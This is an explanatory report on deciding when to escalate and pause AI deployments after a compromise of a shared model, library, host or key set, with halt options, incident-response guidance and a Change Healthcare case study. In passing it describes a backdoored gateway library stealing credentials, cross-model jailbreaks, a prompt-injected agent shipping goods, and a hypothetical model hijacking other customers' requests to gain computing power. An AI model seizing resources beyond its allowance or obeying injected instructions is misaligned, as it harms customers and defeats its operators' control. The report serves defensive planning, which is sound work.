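# When to escalate and pause after a compromise shared by many AI deployments

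## How one compromise reaches many AI systems, and what can be halted

Most AI products are built from other companies' parts. A bank's chat assistant, a hospital's note-taking tool and a shop's refund agent may come from three different firms and still run on the same model, import the same software library, rent computers from the same host and open customer records with access keys that the same vendor holds. A shared component is a model, library, hosting service, plug-in or set of access keys that many separate deployments depend on. A component is compromised when an outsider can read, alter or misuse it, or when nobody can rely on its safeguards any longer. A compromise of a shared component is systemic because it exposes many deployments through the same cause.

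Someone then has to decide whether to escalate and whether to pause, usually with limited evidence and while people are using the systems. Escalating means passing the decision to people with more authority, or telling customers, other companies or government. Pausing means halting a model, feature, connection or training run with the intention of restarting it.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a customer types "I see two charges for one order" into a shop's support chat. The application adds the shop's instructions and the customer's order history, then sends everything to a gateway library, software that lets developers use many model suppliers through one interface. The gateway picks a supplier, attaches the shop's access key and sends the request on. An inference provider, a firm that runs AI models on its own computers for other companies, passes the request to the model. The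 model may reply with plain text or with a structured request to use a tool, in this case the payment system. If it requests the tool, the application carries out the request with a second key and returns the result to the model. This repeats until there is an answer for the customer.

The shop probably wrote only the application, and thousands of other products share the rest. *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) points out that malicious code in a widely used gateway library sits in the path of every request, and the keys travel along that path too. There is more software below the gateway, and few customers have ever looked at it. *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (Cesarano and Monperrus, 2026) examined 48 open-source projects that companies commonly use to build AI systems and found that they depend on 11,508 packages and roughly 392 million lines of code.

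The model layer is far more concentrated. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (Trout, Koyejo and colleagues, 2026), a study of how insurers might cover AI agents, reports that three providers (Anthropic, OpenAI and Google) supply the models for more than 80% of deployments. Three cloud companies supply roughly 60% of the computing those agents run on. Even rivals can share a host. SpaceX, whose AI division develops Grok, rented its Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic for $1.25 billion a month (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*).

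Models that anyone can download spread by copying. In *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) searched public code for 16,977 models on the sharing site Hugging Face that a security scanner had flagged as unsafe. They found 3,757 of the models in use, across more than 5,000 code repositories. One small text classifier, with over 655,000 downloads, turned up in 449 repositories, 82 running applications and 24 models that other people had built from it. A flagged file could run hostile code when a program loads it, but it has not necessarily been tampered with. The coding patterns that the researchers extracted contained no check of where a model came from, so they would have done little to stop a file that had been.

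The blast radius of a compromised component is all the systems and data it can reach. The central point of *AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) is that each party can generally see and control only the parts it manages, so nobody in the chain sees the whole blast radius. For example, the shop knows which customers it serves but cannot inspect the model, while the inference provider can inspect its servers but does not know which of its customers' agents can issue refunds.

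### Four kinds of shared compromise

- **Altered software or weights** (weights are the numbers a model learns in training). Early in 2026 attackers published a backdoored release of the gateway library LiteLLM, which collected the credentials of whoever installed it.
- **Stolen keys.** An intruder copies the access tokens that a chat vendor holds for its customers and logs in to the customers' databases as if it were the vendor.
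- **Exposed data.** Researchers found a flaw affecting every agent on Agentforce, the AI agent platform of the software company Salesforce, through which an outsider could have extracted customer records, as Trout and colleagues recount.
- **Safeguards that fail in every copy of a model.** Someone finds a jailbreak, a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards, and it works in every product built on that model.

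Different kinds of compromise need different remedies. Reinstalling last month's version of a library removes a backdoor, but any keys the backdoor already sent out are still exposed. Replacing those keys locks out the thief but can't undo the copying of a database. Neither step helps against a jailbreak, because no outsider has altered or taken anything.

### Why a common cause does not average out

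If 1,000 deployments each have a 1% chance of failing on a given day, and the causes are separate, about ten fail on a typical day and seldom more than twenty. A support team can plan for that. If one shared library causes every failure instead, the long-run average is still ten a day, but all 1,000 fail together on about one day in a hundred and none fail on the other days.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026), in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, give the general formula. Let N be the number of AI agents, σ² the variance of one agent's error, and ρ the average correlation between the errors of two agents. The variance of the average error is then

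(1 − ρ)σ² / N + ρσ²

Adding agents increases N, which shrinks the left-hand term but leaves the right-hand term unchanged because it does not contain N. To see how large the right-hand term is in practice, the paper tested seven language models in 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between price and true value. What remained was correlated across models, so averaging even an unlimited number of them could not have pushed the variance below 0.010, about half the 0.021 of a single model. The correlation was stronger among more capable models, and whether two models came from the same company made no significant difference.

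In a second experiment, Ross and colleagues gave every agent in a simulated market the same false commentary, which claimed that the displayed fair value was 25 to 30% too high. When all the traders were AI agents, prices strayed five to seven times as far from true value as in the baseline. These are trading errors, not break-ins, and Ross and colleagues leave open whether other fields behave the same way. For a poisoned library, however, ρ needs little estimation. It is close to 1 because every installation carries the same fault, so the term that shrinks as the number of installations grows is close to zero.

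If several operators use the same AI model or update channel, one upstream compromise can reach all of them at once, even if their systems aren't physically connected. Engineers call this common-mode exposure. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a survey by researchers at Australia's national science agency, applies the idea to power, water, transport and other critical infrastructure, where operators plan on the assumption that their systems are separate. In the survey's worked example, a grid operator's AI assistant draws on manuals and vendor notices. An attacker corrupts one of those sources, the assistant recommends an unsafe switching action that looks routine, and an operator short of time accepts it. Other tools then reuse the same wrong information.

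That last step is a cascade, which spreads from one component to the next and may grow on the way, whereas a common cause affects many systems at once. Neumann and Singh illustrate a cascade with a workplace support chatbot. An employee writes that they feel overwhelmed, a database adds recent messages about deadlines, an outside service classifies the case as a crisis, a model writes a crisis response, and a moment of stress ends as a formal report. No single part has to malfunction. The place to stop a common cause is the shared component, while a cascade can be stopped at any link between two components.

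The evidence for cascades between infrastructure operators is thin. Thapa and colleagues describe the empirical record on AI-driven cascades as sparse. Of the 226 sources they retained, 23 dealt with the spread of failures across systems and 157 with new attack and defence capabilities. Trout and colleagues report that, as of July 2026, attacks on weaknesses common to all AI agents had only been demonstrated and had not caused a major loss. They also say that the damage from any one provider is limited because each provider runs several model families that fail in different ways, and because most application developers keep a backup with a rival provider.

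How useful that backup is depends on the kind of compromise. A rival's model is a good backup when a key is stolen or one provider has an outage, but not when both models are reached through the same compromised gateway. The two models may also share faults. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions and found that their errors correlated at 0.74 to 0.82. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) cites an experiment in which coding agents using 23 models wrote 48 versions of the same program, and the versions had substantial common failures. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) warns that counting suppliers may overstate how diverse a set of models is, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that separately built models may share vulnerabilities. Correlated forecasting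 errors do not prove that one jailbreak will work on all three companies' models, but they are a reason to test the backup before relying on it.

### The range of halts, and who can carry them out

A halt can cover anything from one key to all of a company's systems. Any of the steps below can serve as containment, which limits harm before anyone knows the cause.

| Halt | Who can carry it out | What it leaves unsolved |
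|---|---|---|
| Revoke keys (make them invalid) | The service that issued them, and usually the customer whose account they open | Data the intruder has already copied |
| Disable a feature or connection | The application's owner; the tool's vendor, for all its customers | A compromise elsewhere in the chain |
| Cut off a supplier | Each customer, for itself | The exposure of every other customer |
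| Roll back to an earlier version believed to be sound | The customer, for software it installed; only the provider, for a hosted model | Stolen keys, and any weakness the old version shares |
| Withdraw a model | The provider of a hosted model, on its own decision or under a government order | Copies that people have downloaded |
| Stop everything | Each operator, for its own systems; a host, for all its tenants | Data and keys already taken |

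Customers are more likely to overestimate rollback than any other way of halting a compromised system. According to Cesarano and Monperrus, a company can restore its own prompts, filters and libraries, but not a hosted model that the provider has replaced. When OpenAI made GPT-4o more flattering in 2025 and users objected, only OpenAI could restore the older behaviour, which took about a week. Choosing a safe version to restore is also harder for models than for ordinary software. Two training runs of the same recipe produce different weights, so nobody can detect tampering by rebuilding a model from its published recipe and comparing the files.

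Withdrawal works only for models that the provider hosts. Anthropic could take Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 out of use for 19 days in 2026, under a government order, because customers reach those models through servers that someone can switch off. No one can do the same for the flagged classifier with 655,000 downloads, because removing its page would stop new copies but leave existing ones running.

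The practical reason to escalate is that the party that notices a compromise often cannot halt it. Thapa and colleagues find that vendors and operators often have not settled how to divide responsibilities, including who approves updates, who may switch to a fallback and who reports the incident. They propose judging defences by the time from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment, including the minutes people spend confirming an alert, finding someone with authority and checking that the halt worked. Even a very fast detector scores badly if nobody knows how to respond to its alarm.

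Pause readiness is the preparation that shortens those minutes. It consists of the technical means, authority, fallback and rehearsal needed to halt quickly and restart safely. It includes a trigger and a restart condition. The trigger is evidence or a threshold that starts an escalation or a pause under a rule set in advance. The restart condition is what someone must show before the system comes back on.

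### When halting is worth its cost

The following comparison is an illustration, with invented numbers. Let p be the probability that a suspected compromise is real and active, h the harm per hour if it is, and c the cost per hour of halting. Halting for the time needed to learn more is worthwhile when

p × h > c

Suppose the shop's security team reads a warning that its gateway library may contain a backdoor. The team estimates a 10% probability that the shop is compromised (p), harm of $50,000 an hour if it is (h), and a halting cost of $2,000 an hour in lost sales and extra staff (c). Expected harm is $5,000 an hour, more than the cost of halting, so the shop halts. Two hours later, the team concludes from its logs that the shop probably never installed the suspect release, and lowers p to 2%. Expected harm is now $1,000 an hour, so the shop restarts. The break-even probability is c divided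 by h, here 4%. A team can calculate this in advance and use it as its trigger.

A full halt can pass the test and still be worse than a narrower one. Suppose that revoking the payment key alone would prevent 80% of the harm at a cost of $300 an hour. That would avoid $4,000 an hour in expected harm, for a net gain of $3,700, compared with $3,000 for the full halt. Stopping the rest of the system would cost another $1,700 an hour but avoid only $1,000 of expected harm.

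Research on computer intrusions structures the decision similarly, with more mathematics. *Optimal Security Response to Network Intrusions in IT Systems* (2025) treats the defender's choice as a stopping problem, in which the defender keeps the service running until the attacker gets in, then interrupts it. The difficulty is recognising when the attacker has got in. *A Markov Decision Process Model for Intrusion Tolerance Problems* (2025) compares waiting, defending and resetting the system. When the attacker loses nothing by trying, the best policy is to reset if resetting causes the defender little loss, to defend if only defending does, and to wait if both cause large losses.

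If 1,000 identical shops depend on the same library, harm per hour rises to $50 million and the cost of halting to $2 million. Since p is the same for all of them, expected harm is $5 million an hour, and its ratio to the cost of halting is unchanged. The number of deployments alone therefore does not decide whether to pause. But wrongly pausing and wrongly continuing each cost a thousand times as much as they would for one shop, while having five engineers examine the library costs the same. This is a reason to escalate a doubt about a shared component much earlier than one would pause it.

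Three circumstances shift the balance, and the simplest is irreversible harm. If the first hour of a real attack would expose medical records and cause $500,000 in damage that nobody can undo, the break-even probability for that hour drops from 4% to 0.4%. Halting can protect the records only before they are exposed.

When stolen access lets an intruder reach further systems, h grows with time. At a p of 1%, the shop's expected harm in the first hour is $500, below the $2,000 cost of halting for that hour. But if the harm doubles every hour as the intruder reaches new systems, the expected harm over five hours is $15,500, compared with $10,000 for a five-hour halt. By then, switching off the compromised library may no longer stop the intruder. The LiteLLM backdoor stole this kind of access by taking the credentials for victims' cloud accounts and servers.

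The third circumstance, by contrast, weakens the case for a halt. The shop's figure of $2,000 an hour holds only if a rival model or temporary staff can take over. If every customer of a large provider needs the same substitute in the same hour, there may not be enough of it. If c rises to $8,000 per shop as a result, a halt that was justified for one shop at $5,000 of expected harm is no longer justified for all of them together.

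Overlapping outages at Claude, Grok and ChatGPT on September 3, 2026 showed on a small scale how customers can lose several AI services at once, though no compromise has been disclosed as the cause. Claude began returning errors at about 13:23 UTC and Grok at 13:30, according to CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages*. A routing error then kept some users out of ChatGPT from about 14:43 to 15:17, while the other two were still recovering, according to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026). Single outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, called it unusual for all three to go down at once. Grok's developer traced its outage to a data centre in Memphis and apologised to "impacted compute partners", but nobody has confirmed a common cause. Whatever the cause, a company that ran on Claude and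 kept ChatGPT in reserve could have lost access to both. A provider planning a deliberate halt can ease the rush to other services by switching customers off in groups, but the last groups stay exposed to the compromise for longer.

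## Response plans written before an incident

*Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023) describes how a developer could restrict or withdraw a model it has already released. It focuses on catastrophes, such as a model that turns out to help people design pathogens after pre-release tests missed the danger. It adapts the plan's four stages (preparation, monitoring and analysis, execution, and recovery and follow-up) from a guide to computer security incidents by NIST, the US standards agency. Most later guidance on AI incidents also builds on NIST's work, so it follows roughly the same order.

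The plan covers only models that stay under the developer's control, because a developer could not enforce most of the restrictions on downloaded copies.

### From blocking one user to a full shutdown

A developer can combine restrictions from five groups, and can apply them by hand or let software trigger them.

| Restriction | What the developer does | Limits and side effects |
|---|---|---|
| By user | Blocks particular people or groups, or admits only those on an approved list | The developer may know a shop but not the shop's customers |
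| By request rate | Caps the prompts users can send, the calls a model can make to outside services, or the number of users or applications | Slows misuse without ending it |
| By capability | Filters outputs, shortens the text a model can take in at once, resets long sessions, stops customers from retraining the model, limits its autonomy, or trains a dangerous skill out of it | A shorter text limit breaks applications with longer prompts; training may only steer the model away from a skill it still has |
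| By use | Bans high-stakes applications, offers a narrower version of the model, or cuts off tools such as web browsing | The developer has to know who its customers are and what they do |
| Shutdown | Withdraws the model, cuts power to its servers, deletes it, or bars its return until an independent review | Applications built on the model may stop working |

*Deployment corrections* illustrates the choice with two hypothetical cases. In one, political groups use AI agents to destabilise a small country, and the developer lowers the hourly prompt limit for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. In the other, someone leaks a rival's model, and people use it to write attacks that get past the developer's filters faster than the developer can repair the filters. This developer considers keeping its approved customers connected but decides against it, because attackers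 could break into their accounts and use them to continue the attacks.

An approved list is useful against misuse by strangers but much less useful against a compromised component, because a hospital that deserves its place on the list may still be running the same altered library as everyone else.

O'Brien and colleagues draw on emergency shutdown in nuclear reactors, stock exchanges and lifts, which all have ways to stop before a fault becomes a disaster. Stopping an AI model safely is harder, because a sudden halt can break customers' applications and, in some industries, cause deaths. The precedents available in 2023 were easy because few other products depended on the withdrawn systems. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta withdrew its model Galactica after three days. O'Brien and colleagues feared that companies would become less willing to withdraw models as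 more products came to rely on them.

### Preparation: triggers and authority

The developer first lists the threats it wants to prepare for, then writes down what evidence of each would trigger a response and what that response would be. In the paper's example, the trigger is evidence that someone has used the model to design a dangerous new pathogen, or a harmless organism that takes the same skills to design. The developer then calls an emergency meeting, keeps the model available only to safety-critical customers, and moves everyone else to an older model until it has fixed the problem. A written trigger like this serves the same purpose as the shop's break-even probability of 4%, but nobody has to estimate anything during the incident.

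Developers should also agree on fallbacks with their customers in advance, especially where an interruption could hurt people. The options include an older model, ordinary software and human staff. O'Brien and colleagues want contracts to require these fallbacks and to state that the developer may restrict the model.

They do not say who should have the authority to halt, but they describe ways of sharing it. At Toyota, any production line worker can pull a cord to stop the line, and Amazon lets customer support staff withdraw a product after reports of defects. In a third invented case, a security team finds at 5 a.m. that it needs to shut down a model while the chief executive and the head of security are asleep. The team's leader consults the written plan and shuts the model down without further approval.

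CoSAI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), from an industry coalition on AI security, assigns the decision more precisely. An incident commander is accountable for taking a model offline, an engineer carries it out, lawyers advise, and the communications team is kept informed. At 5 a.m., however, getting legal advice could take longer than the shutdown. A company can avoid this delay by getting the advice beforehand and writing it into the plan.

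There is a little evidence that such preparation helps. O'Brien and colleagues cite Microsoft's technology chief, Kevin Scott, who credited preparation with reducing red tape when the company repaired its Bing chatbot in 2023. But many companies may not be preparing. In a talk abstract published by NIST (2026), Robert Saul, who runs the customer incident response team at Amazon Web Services, writes that organisations are deploying AI faster than they are updating their response plans. He works with customers in trouble, so he may see the worst-prepared ones.

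### Monitoring: how a trigger can fire too late

The 5 a.m. case also shows how hard it is to choose a trigger. A model has been hijacking other customers' requests to gain computing power, so those customers receive answers unrelated to their questions. Between 1 and 2 a.m. about 15% of answers are wrong in this way, and over the next hour the share rises to 30%. Most answers go straight into other software, and people see only one wrong answer in ten. An automatic rule cuts off all but essential customers once users mark 3% of answers as unsatisfactory.

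If everyone who sees a wrong answer marks it, 15% wrong answers produce a complaint rate of only 1.5%. The rate reaches 3% when 30% of answers are wrong. If only half of them complain, the rule does not fire even at that error rate. So user complaints are a poor trigger for a model whose answers mostly feed other programs.

Lowering the threshold would bring more false alarms, and people who receive too many start to ignore them. O'Brien and colleagues suggest matching the threshold to the response, so that weak evidence is enough to switch on an output filter but a shutdown needs much stronger evidence. Staff then sort the alarms into real incidents, harmless events such as an approved security test, and errors.

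Microsoft's *Incident response readiness for AI systems* recommends watching for signals that ordinary security monitoring misses, including unusual outputs, sudden increases in user reports, and changes in the confidence of safety classifiers (software that judges whether content is harmful). A customer cannot see most of what happens inside a supplier's model, but it can send the model the same test questions every day and compare the answers. The *GenAI Incident Response Guide* (2025) from OWASP, a non-profit software security community, recommends this kind of monitoring. A change in the answers may come from poisoned data or an unannounced routine update, so it is a reason to escalate and ask the supplier before halting anything.

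Poor monitoring can also make a halt larger than it needs to be. The *AI-IRS Approach Book for AI Incident Response* (2026), from Japan's AI Safety Institute, classifies systems by whether operators can observe what is going wrong and whether they can control it. It warns that operators who can control a system but not observe it tend to shut down too much. For example, an assistant may answer questions from a collection of company documents, one of which accidentally contains personal data. If the operators can find that file, they can remove it and leave the assistant running. If they can't, they may have to switch off the whole system.

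The information needed for a narrow halt may be sensitive, since it includes what users typed and what the model answered. Microsoft notes that many AI systems keep few logs to protect privacy, which leaves investigators with less evidence. It advises companies to resolve this conflict between privacy and investigation before an incident.

### Execution: the first hour

In the execution stage, the developer alerts government and industry partners, judges how severe the incident is, contains it, and moves customers to their fallbacks. It also begins to repair the cause, which may take much longer than containment. If someone uses a model to design a pathogen, the developer can close the account in minutes, but that won't retrieve a design that is already circulating. Other people can also get the same help from the model until the developer changes it.

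According to Microsoft, a company should be able to carry out at least one containment action, such as blocking known harmful inputs or restricting access, within 60 minutes of declaring an incident, without waiting to learn the cause. It should then extend these measures to related variants of the problem over the first 24 hours and repair the source over the following days or weeks.

Each of these steps should have an owner and written criteria for starting and ending it. For the shop, the first step might start when the payment system reports refunds that no customer requested. It might end when the shop has revoked the payment key and an hour has passed without another such refund. Microsoft also wants a watch period after each step, because a model can answer a prompt safely in one test and harmfully in the next.

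The one-hour target is a judgement, and Microsoft gives no measurements to support it. The hour starts only when someone declares an incident, so a company could meet the target after days of unnoticed harm. Thapa and colleagues' measure would include those days because it runs from the start of unsafe behaviour to its containment. A second target, for the time between the first warning and the declaration, would cover part of that delay. It would also fit the advice on Microsoft's security blog that escalating unnecessarily has minor consequences, while escalating late can have serious ones.

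Containing an incident quickly can conflict with preserving evidence. Microsoft recommends containing first and investigating in parallel. CoSAI recommends making forensic copies of evidence, including model weights and databases, before containment. It also lists clearing an assistant's memory as a way to contain an attack, although this could erase evidence because the memory may hold the attacker's instructions.

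Waiting for a large copy to finish makes little sense during an active theft. The shop can revoke its payment key at once, since this deletes nothing, and then copy the assistant's memory before clearing it. Continuous logging makes the choice easier because much of the evidence is already stored safely.

AI agents allow for an intermediate step. According to KPMG's summary, NIST's preliminary draft *Cybersecurity AI Profile* (2025) proposes that response plans for AI systems include disabling a model's autonomy, analysing its logs and restoring a validated version. With its autonomy off, the shop's agent could still draft a refund for an employee to approve. The option will matter more as agents take on more important work. CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, described agents as increasingly part of mission-critical environments when it announced joint guidance on them with agencies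 from four allied countries.

### Recovery: who decides that it is safe

O'Brien and colleagues set a very high bar for bringing back a model that has proved capable of causing a catastrophe. They suggest extensive testing, ideally with outside auditors, and retiring the model if no repair is good enough. An older version may also be unsafe, so in the 5 a.m. case the company refuses to restore any earlier model until it knows whether that model could hijack requests too.

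Clinical trials already separate the decision to stop from the decision to restart. AstraZeneca, Johnson & Johnson and Eli Lilly all paused Covid-19 trials after participants fell ill, before anyone knew whether the treatment was responsible. In such trials, an independent safety board investigates and recommends whether to resume, and regulators review its advice. This can be slow. AstraZeneca, for example, needed approval from regulators in five countries to continue one trial. A similar rule for AI would let one employee halt a model but require several people, some from outside the company, to agree to restart it.

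Commercial contracts can discourage developers from halting a model. If a developer has guaranteed its customers a minimum uptime, every hour of a halt brings it closer to a penalty. O'Brien and colleagues therefore recommend that these contracts include exceptions for emergencies, so that developers are not pressured into restoring a dangerous model. CoSAI adds that service should return in phases, with management approval at the main steps and closer monitoring than usual.

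Restoring the model does not correct what it did while it was compromised. OWASP advises customers to reassess every output from that period, using another provider or internal checks. The shop would have to review the refunds its agent approved as well as test the agent's next answers. OWASP also recommends asking the supplier for a written closure statement covering what the supplier repaired and what risk remains.

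### Why a company may hesitate to halt

A developer that withdraws a model can lose revenue, reputation and customers, and can face legal claims if its contracts do not allow the withdrawal. Competition makes the decision harder because a company that halts loses customers to less cautious rivals, and an openly available model may soon offer the same dangerous capability anyway. O'Brien and colleagues also worry that competition gives companies a reason to test less before release and rely on corrections afterwards.

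They propose contracts that permit restrictions, refunds or credits for customers, and industry-wide agreement on how to respond. A more unusual idea comes from shipping, where owners pool large losses in mutual insurance clubs. AI companies could use such a club to cover part of the cost when one of them has to withdraw a model, provided its rules kept careless members from shifting their losses onto the others. Some developers have since published their own commitments to pause.

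When a compromise affects a shared component, such as a poisoned library that many companies installed, halting gives rivals less of an advantage because they have the same problem. But a company that discovers the poisoning early still has a reason to wait, since halting first means losing customers to rivals that have not yet noticed. Telling those rivals removes this reason to wait and also protects their customers.

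### A readiness list

The guidance comes down to eight preparations, applied here to the shop's support chat.

| Item | What the shop needs | What supports it |
|---|---|---|
| Inventory of components | Each model, library version, host, tool and key, with its owner and the work that depends on it | Evidence of need: common AI projects rest on thousands of packages |
| Person with authority to halt | Someone on every shift who can stop the chat without asking, and a deputy | Mostly judgement, plus one executive's account of the Bing repair |
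| Tested switch | Separate controls for the payment tool, the gateway and the whole chat, which work even if the chat system is compromised | Tay, Galactica and Claude Fable 5 show that providers can withdraw hosted models; the one-hour target is judgement |
| Fallback with enough capacity | Staff or another service, with a known limit on how many customers they can help | The outages of September 2026 show that a main and a reserve service can be down together; how much capacity to hold is judgement |
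| Preserved logs | Prompts, answers, model versions, tool calls and key use, stored where an intruder in the chat system cannot delete them | Models may answer differently each time, so nobody can reliably recreate lost outputs |
| Customer notice | A drafted message and a contact list that does not depend on the chat | Judgement |
| Rehearsal | A discussion of a realistic case, and a timed drill with the real switch | Judgement |
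| Restart condition | Written tests, and a named person who confirms that the system has passed them | Judgement, with vaccine trials as a precedent |

The evidence in the right-hand column mostly shows that companies have a gap to fill, not how much faster they contain a compromise after filling it. The case for the inventory and the logs is still the strongest, because even a skilled team cannot disconnect a library it does not know it has or read a record it never kept.

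Response plans can easily overlook staff capacity. If the shop's chat handles 600 conversations an hour and a temporary worker can handle ten, replacing the chat completely would take 60 people. With six people, the shop can help one customer in ten, so it has to plan which problems to handle first, perhaps disputed payments before questions about delivery.

The switch also needs more planning than some guidance suggests. For a compromised model supplier, OWASP's steps include disabling the code that connects to it and replacing the associated keys. If disabling the code means editing and releasing a new version of the application, that could take the whole hour. A setting that an employee can change immediately would be faster. The AI Safety Institute recommends an isolated control interface with higher privileges, which keeps working if the AI system stops working.

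Recommendations for rehearsals differ widely. CoSAI suggests discussion exercises every quarter, along with technical drills to practise containment and measure response times. Microsoft asks for at least one discussion exercise a year on an AI-specific problem, such as one with no clear cause. The right interval probably depends on how often the system changes. A discussion can reveal that two managers each expect the other to decide, but it takes a drill to discover that the switch no longer works because someone renamed the service it controls.

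### When no single organisation controls the system

Many of these steps are harder when the compromised part belongs to a supplier. *Deployment corrections* assumes a developer that can see how people use its model, restrict the model and test the repair. No single organization can do all of this for the shop's chat, and withdrawing the model would not fix a poisoned gateway library.

Without a response plan, a company first struggles to identify the cause of an incident. The AI Safety Institute describes a fictional company whose AI agent reads an outside report containing hidden instructions and ships goods in the middle of the night. The model's developer says the model is working normally, and the firm that supplied the agent says the command was unexpected, so the company still doesn't know what to switch off. In the institute's example of a better response, a monitoring system detects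 the abnormal command in the agent's logs and blocks the shipment while other work continues.

The institute would eventually let an AI system infer the cause of an incident and choose the narrowest halt. This could save time, but the system would need to run separately from the agent, because one compromise could disable both if they shared a model or host.

Evidence is also divided between the customer and the supplier. A customer of a hosted model can't follow CoSAI's advice to copy the model weights, because it doesn't have them. The shop can preserve its prompts, answers and tool calls, but it depends on the supplier's investigation for the rest. OWASP advises demanding an account of the root cause, and a customer has more leverage if its contract already requires one.

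Even if every company meets Microsoft's target, their delays can add up. Suppose a hosting firm declares an incident at noon, contains it by 1 p.m. and only then warns the gateway company. The gateway company takes another hour before it warns the shop, and the shop takes an hour to act. Each has acted within 60 minutes, yet the shop's payment key stays active until 3 p.m. If the host warned everyone at noon, all three could finish by 1 p.m. A supplier should therefore send its first notice when it declares the incident, even if it can only say which keys or versions are in doubt. Some notices have legal deadlines, but a useful warning may have to go out much sooner.

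Notices also have to reach people who aren't the supplier's direct customers. O'Brien and colleagues advise contacting safety-critical customers first, but a model provider may not know that one of its customers resells the model to a hospital. The reseller has to pass the warning on, so its inventory needs to include the people who depend on it as well as its suppliers.

O'Brien and colleagues point out that most AI systems run on large clusters owned by cloud providers, which may be able to find out who is running a model and turn it off. Their control is less precise than the developer's, because they may be able to remove a whole model but not restrict one of its features. The paper recommends that developers, cloud providers and regulators write a joint plan. It would state what information each holds, which restrictions each can apply, when they must inform one another and how they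 will decide. The gateway company and some large customers would need to join the rehearsals, since a drill inside one company cannot test whether a warning reaches the next.

A warning sent to thousands of companies can also be wrong. The AI Safety Institute proposes an early warning network for AI vulnerabilities and signs of trouble, with limits on who sees which information and a procedure for correcting false alarms. The correction matters as much as the warning, because companies that halted when warned will stay offline until they receive it. The sender can help by including in the warning the time of the next update and the evidence that would lead it to withdraw the alarm.

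## The cost of disconnecting a shared service: Change Healthcare, 2024

After the attack on Change Healthcare, the company's owner deliberately disconnected a service that much of American healthcare relied on. Hospitals, officials and the owner then measured some of the effects, which is why this report includes the attack even though it is not an AI case.

Change is a clearinghouse, a firm that carries messages and money between healthcare providers and insurers. Before treating a patient, a clinic asks the insurer whether the patient is covered and, for some treatments, requests approval (prior authorisation). Afterwards the clinic sends a claim, and the insurer sends back a payment with an explanation. Pharmacies do much the same while the customer waits at the counter.

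Change handled 15 billion transactions a year, or nearly 40% of all medical claims, according to the House Energy and Commerce Committee's *What We Learned*. UnitedHealth Group, an insurer and health services company, bought Change in October 2022. When the US Justice Department examined the purchase, it found internal Change documents stating that the healthcare system "would not work without Change Healthcare" (Riggi, 2024, *AHA Testimony for Energy and Commerce Subcommittee Hearing on Cybersecurity*).

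### Nine days of intrusion and an immediate halt

On February 12, 2024, intruders used stolen credentials to log in through a remote-access portal that did not require a second proof of identity. They then reached the server that manages accounts across the company and copied health data between February 17 and 20, according to UnitedHealth Group's *Responses to Questions for the Record for Andrew Witty*. UnitedHealth discovered the intruders only on February 21, when they launched ransomware, software that encrypts a victim's files so the attacker can demand money for the key.

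Staff immediately cut the connections to Change's data centres. Andrew Witty, then UnitedHealth's chief executive, was in a board meeting at the time. He later told senators that his team had disconnected Change "even before I'd been briefed", according to the newsletter Report on Patient Privacy (2024).

The team was able to cut the connections without knowing how the intruders had got in or who they were. In its first notice to investors, UnitedHealth Group (2024) blamed a suspected nation-state group, but the attackers turned out to be a criminal gang known as ALPHV or BlackCat.

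The disruption reached more than 100 applications, including pharmacy, medical record, dental and payment services, as SecurityWeek reported.

### From disconnection to restoration

UnitedHealth rebuilt Change's systems on a separate network instead of cleaning the old ones. It replaced thousands of laptops and restored services from backups made before the incident. Before customers could use each service again, staff had to change its keys and credentials, scan it with tools from at least two vendors, and test its security.

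Pharmacy services came first because patients needed their medicines. The dates below come from Witty's written Senate testimony (*Testimony of Andrew Witty*, 2024), a staff memo for a hearing of the House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations (*Examining the Change Healthcare Cyberattack*, 2024), Cybersecurity Dive's running updates (2024), and UnitedHealth's answers to senators.

| Service | Days after disconnection | What had returned | Source |
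|---|---|---|---|
| Pharmacy claims | 15 (March 7) | 99% of the pharmacies that had used the service could process claims | Witty |
| Electronic payments | 23 (March 15) | The platform worked, but insurers still had to be reconnected; in late April, payments were at about 86% of their earlier level | House Subcommittee on Oversight and Investigations; Witty |
| Medical claims | 31 to 32 (March 23–24) | The largest clearinghouses were due back online, with more than $14 billion in charges ready for processing | Cybersecurity Dive |
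| Smaller products, such as eligibility software and analytical tools | More than 80 (after mid-May) | About 90% of Change's functions worked; most of the rest were of this kind | UnitedHealth Group |

UnitedHealth's own insurance business was receiving a normal volume of claims by mid-March, about a week before Change's largest clearinghouses were due back. Many providers were sending claims through a competitor or a similar service run by Optum, the UnitedHealth division that owns Change. Figures for the whole health system therefore reflect both how well customers found substitutes and how fast UnitedHealth repaired the service.

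### Effects on hospitals and patients

The best-known measurements come from the American Hospital Association's *Change Healthcare Cyberattack Having Significant Disruptions on Patient Care, Hospitals’ Finances* (2024). The association sent a survey to every US hospital, and 960 answered between March 9 and 12, when pharmacy services had largely returned but the main claims systems had not.

Of these hospitals, 74% reported a direct effect on patient care. Nearly 40% said patients had difficulty getting care because of delays in insurers' requirements, such as prior authorisation. The survey shows how widespread the disruption was, but it did not count the patients affected or measure how ill anyone became as a result.

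The financial effects were more widespread. About 94% of hospitals reported a financial impact, more than half called it "significant or serious", and 82% said it hurt their cash flow. Of the hospitals with cash flow problems, more than a third (a little over a quarter of all respondents) said the disruption affected over half of their revenue, and nearly 60% (nearly half of all respondents) put the effect at $1 million a day or more.

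Hospitals made these estimates themselves in the middle of the crisis, and the association was lobbying for relief on their behalf. Hospitals in trouble may also have been more likely to answer. But a separate figure based on claims data is consistent with them. Riggi cites the analytics firm Kodiak Solutions, which found that the value of claims submitted by its 1,850 hospital and 250,000 physician clients had fallen by $6.3 billion.

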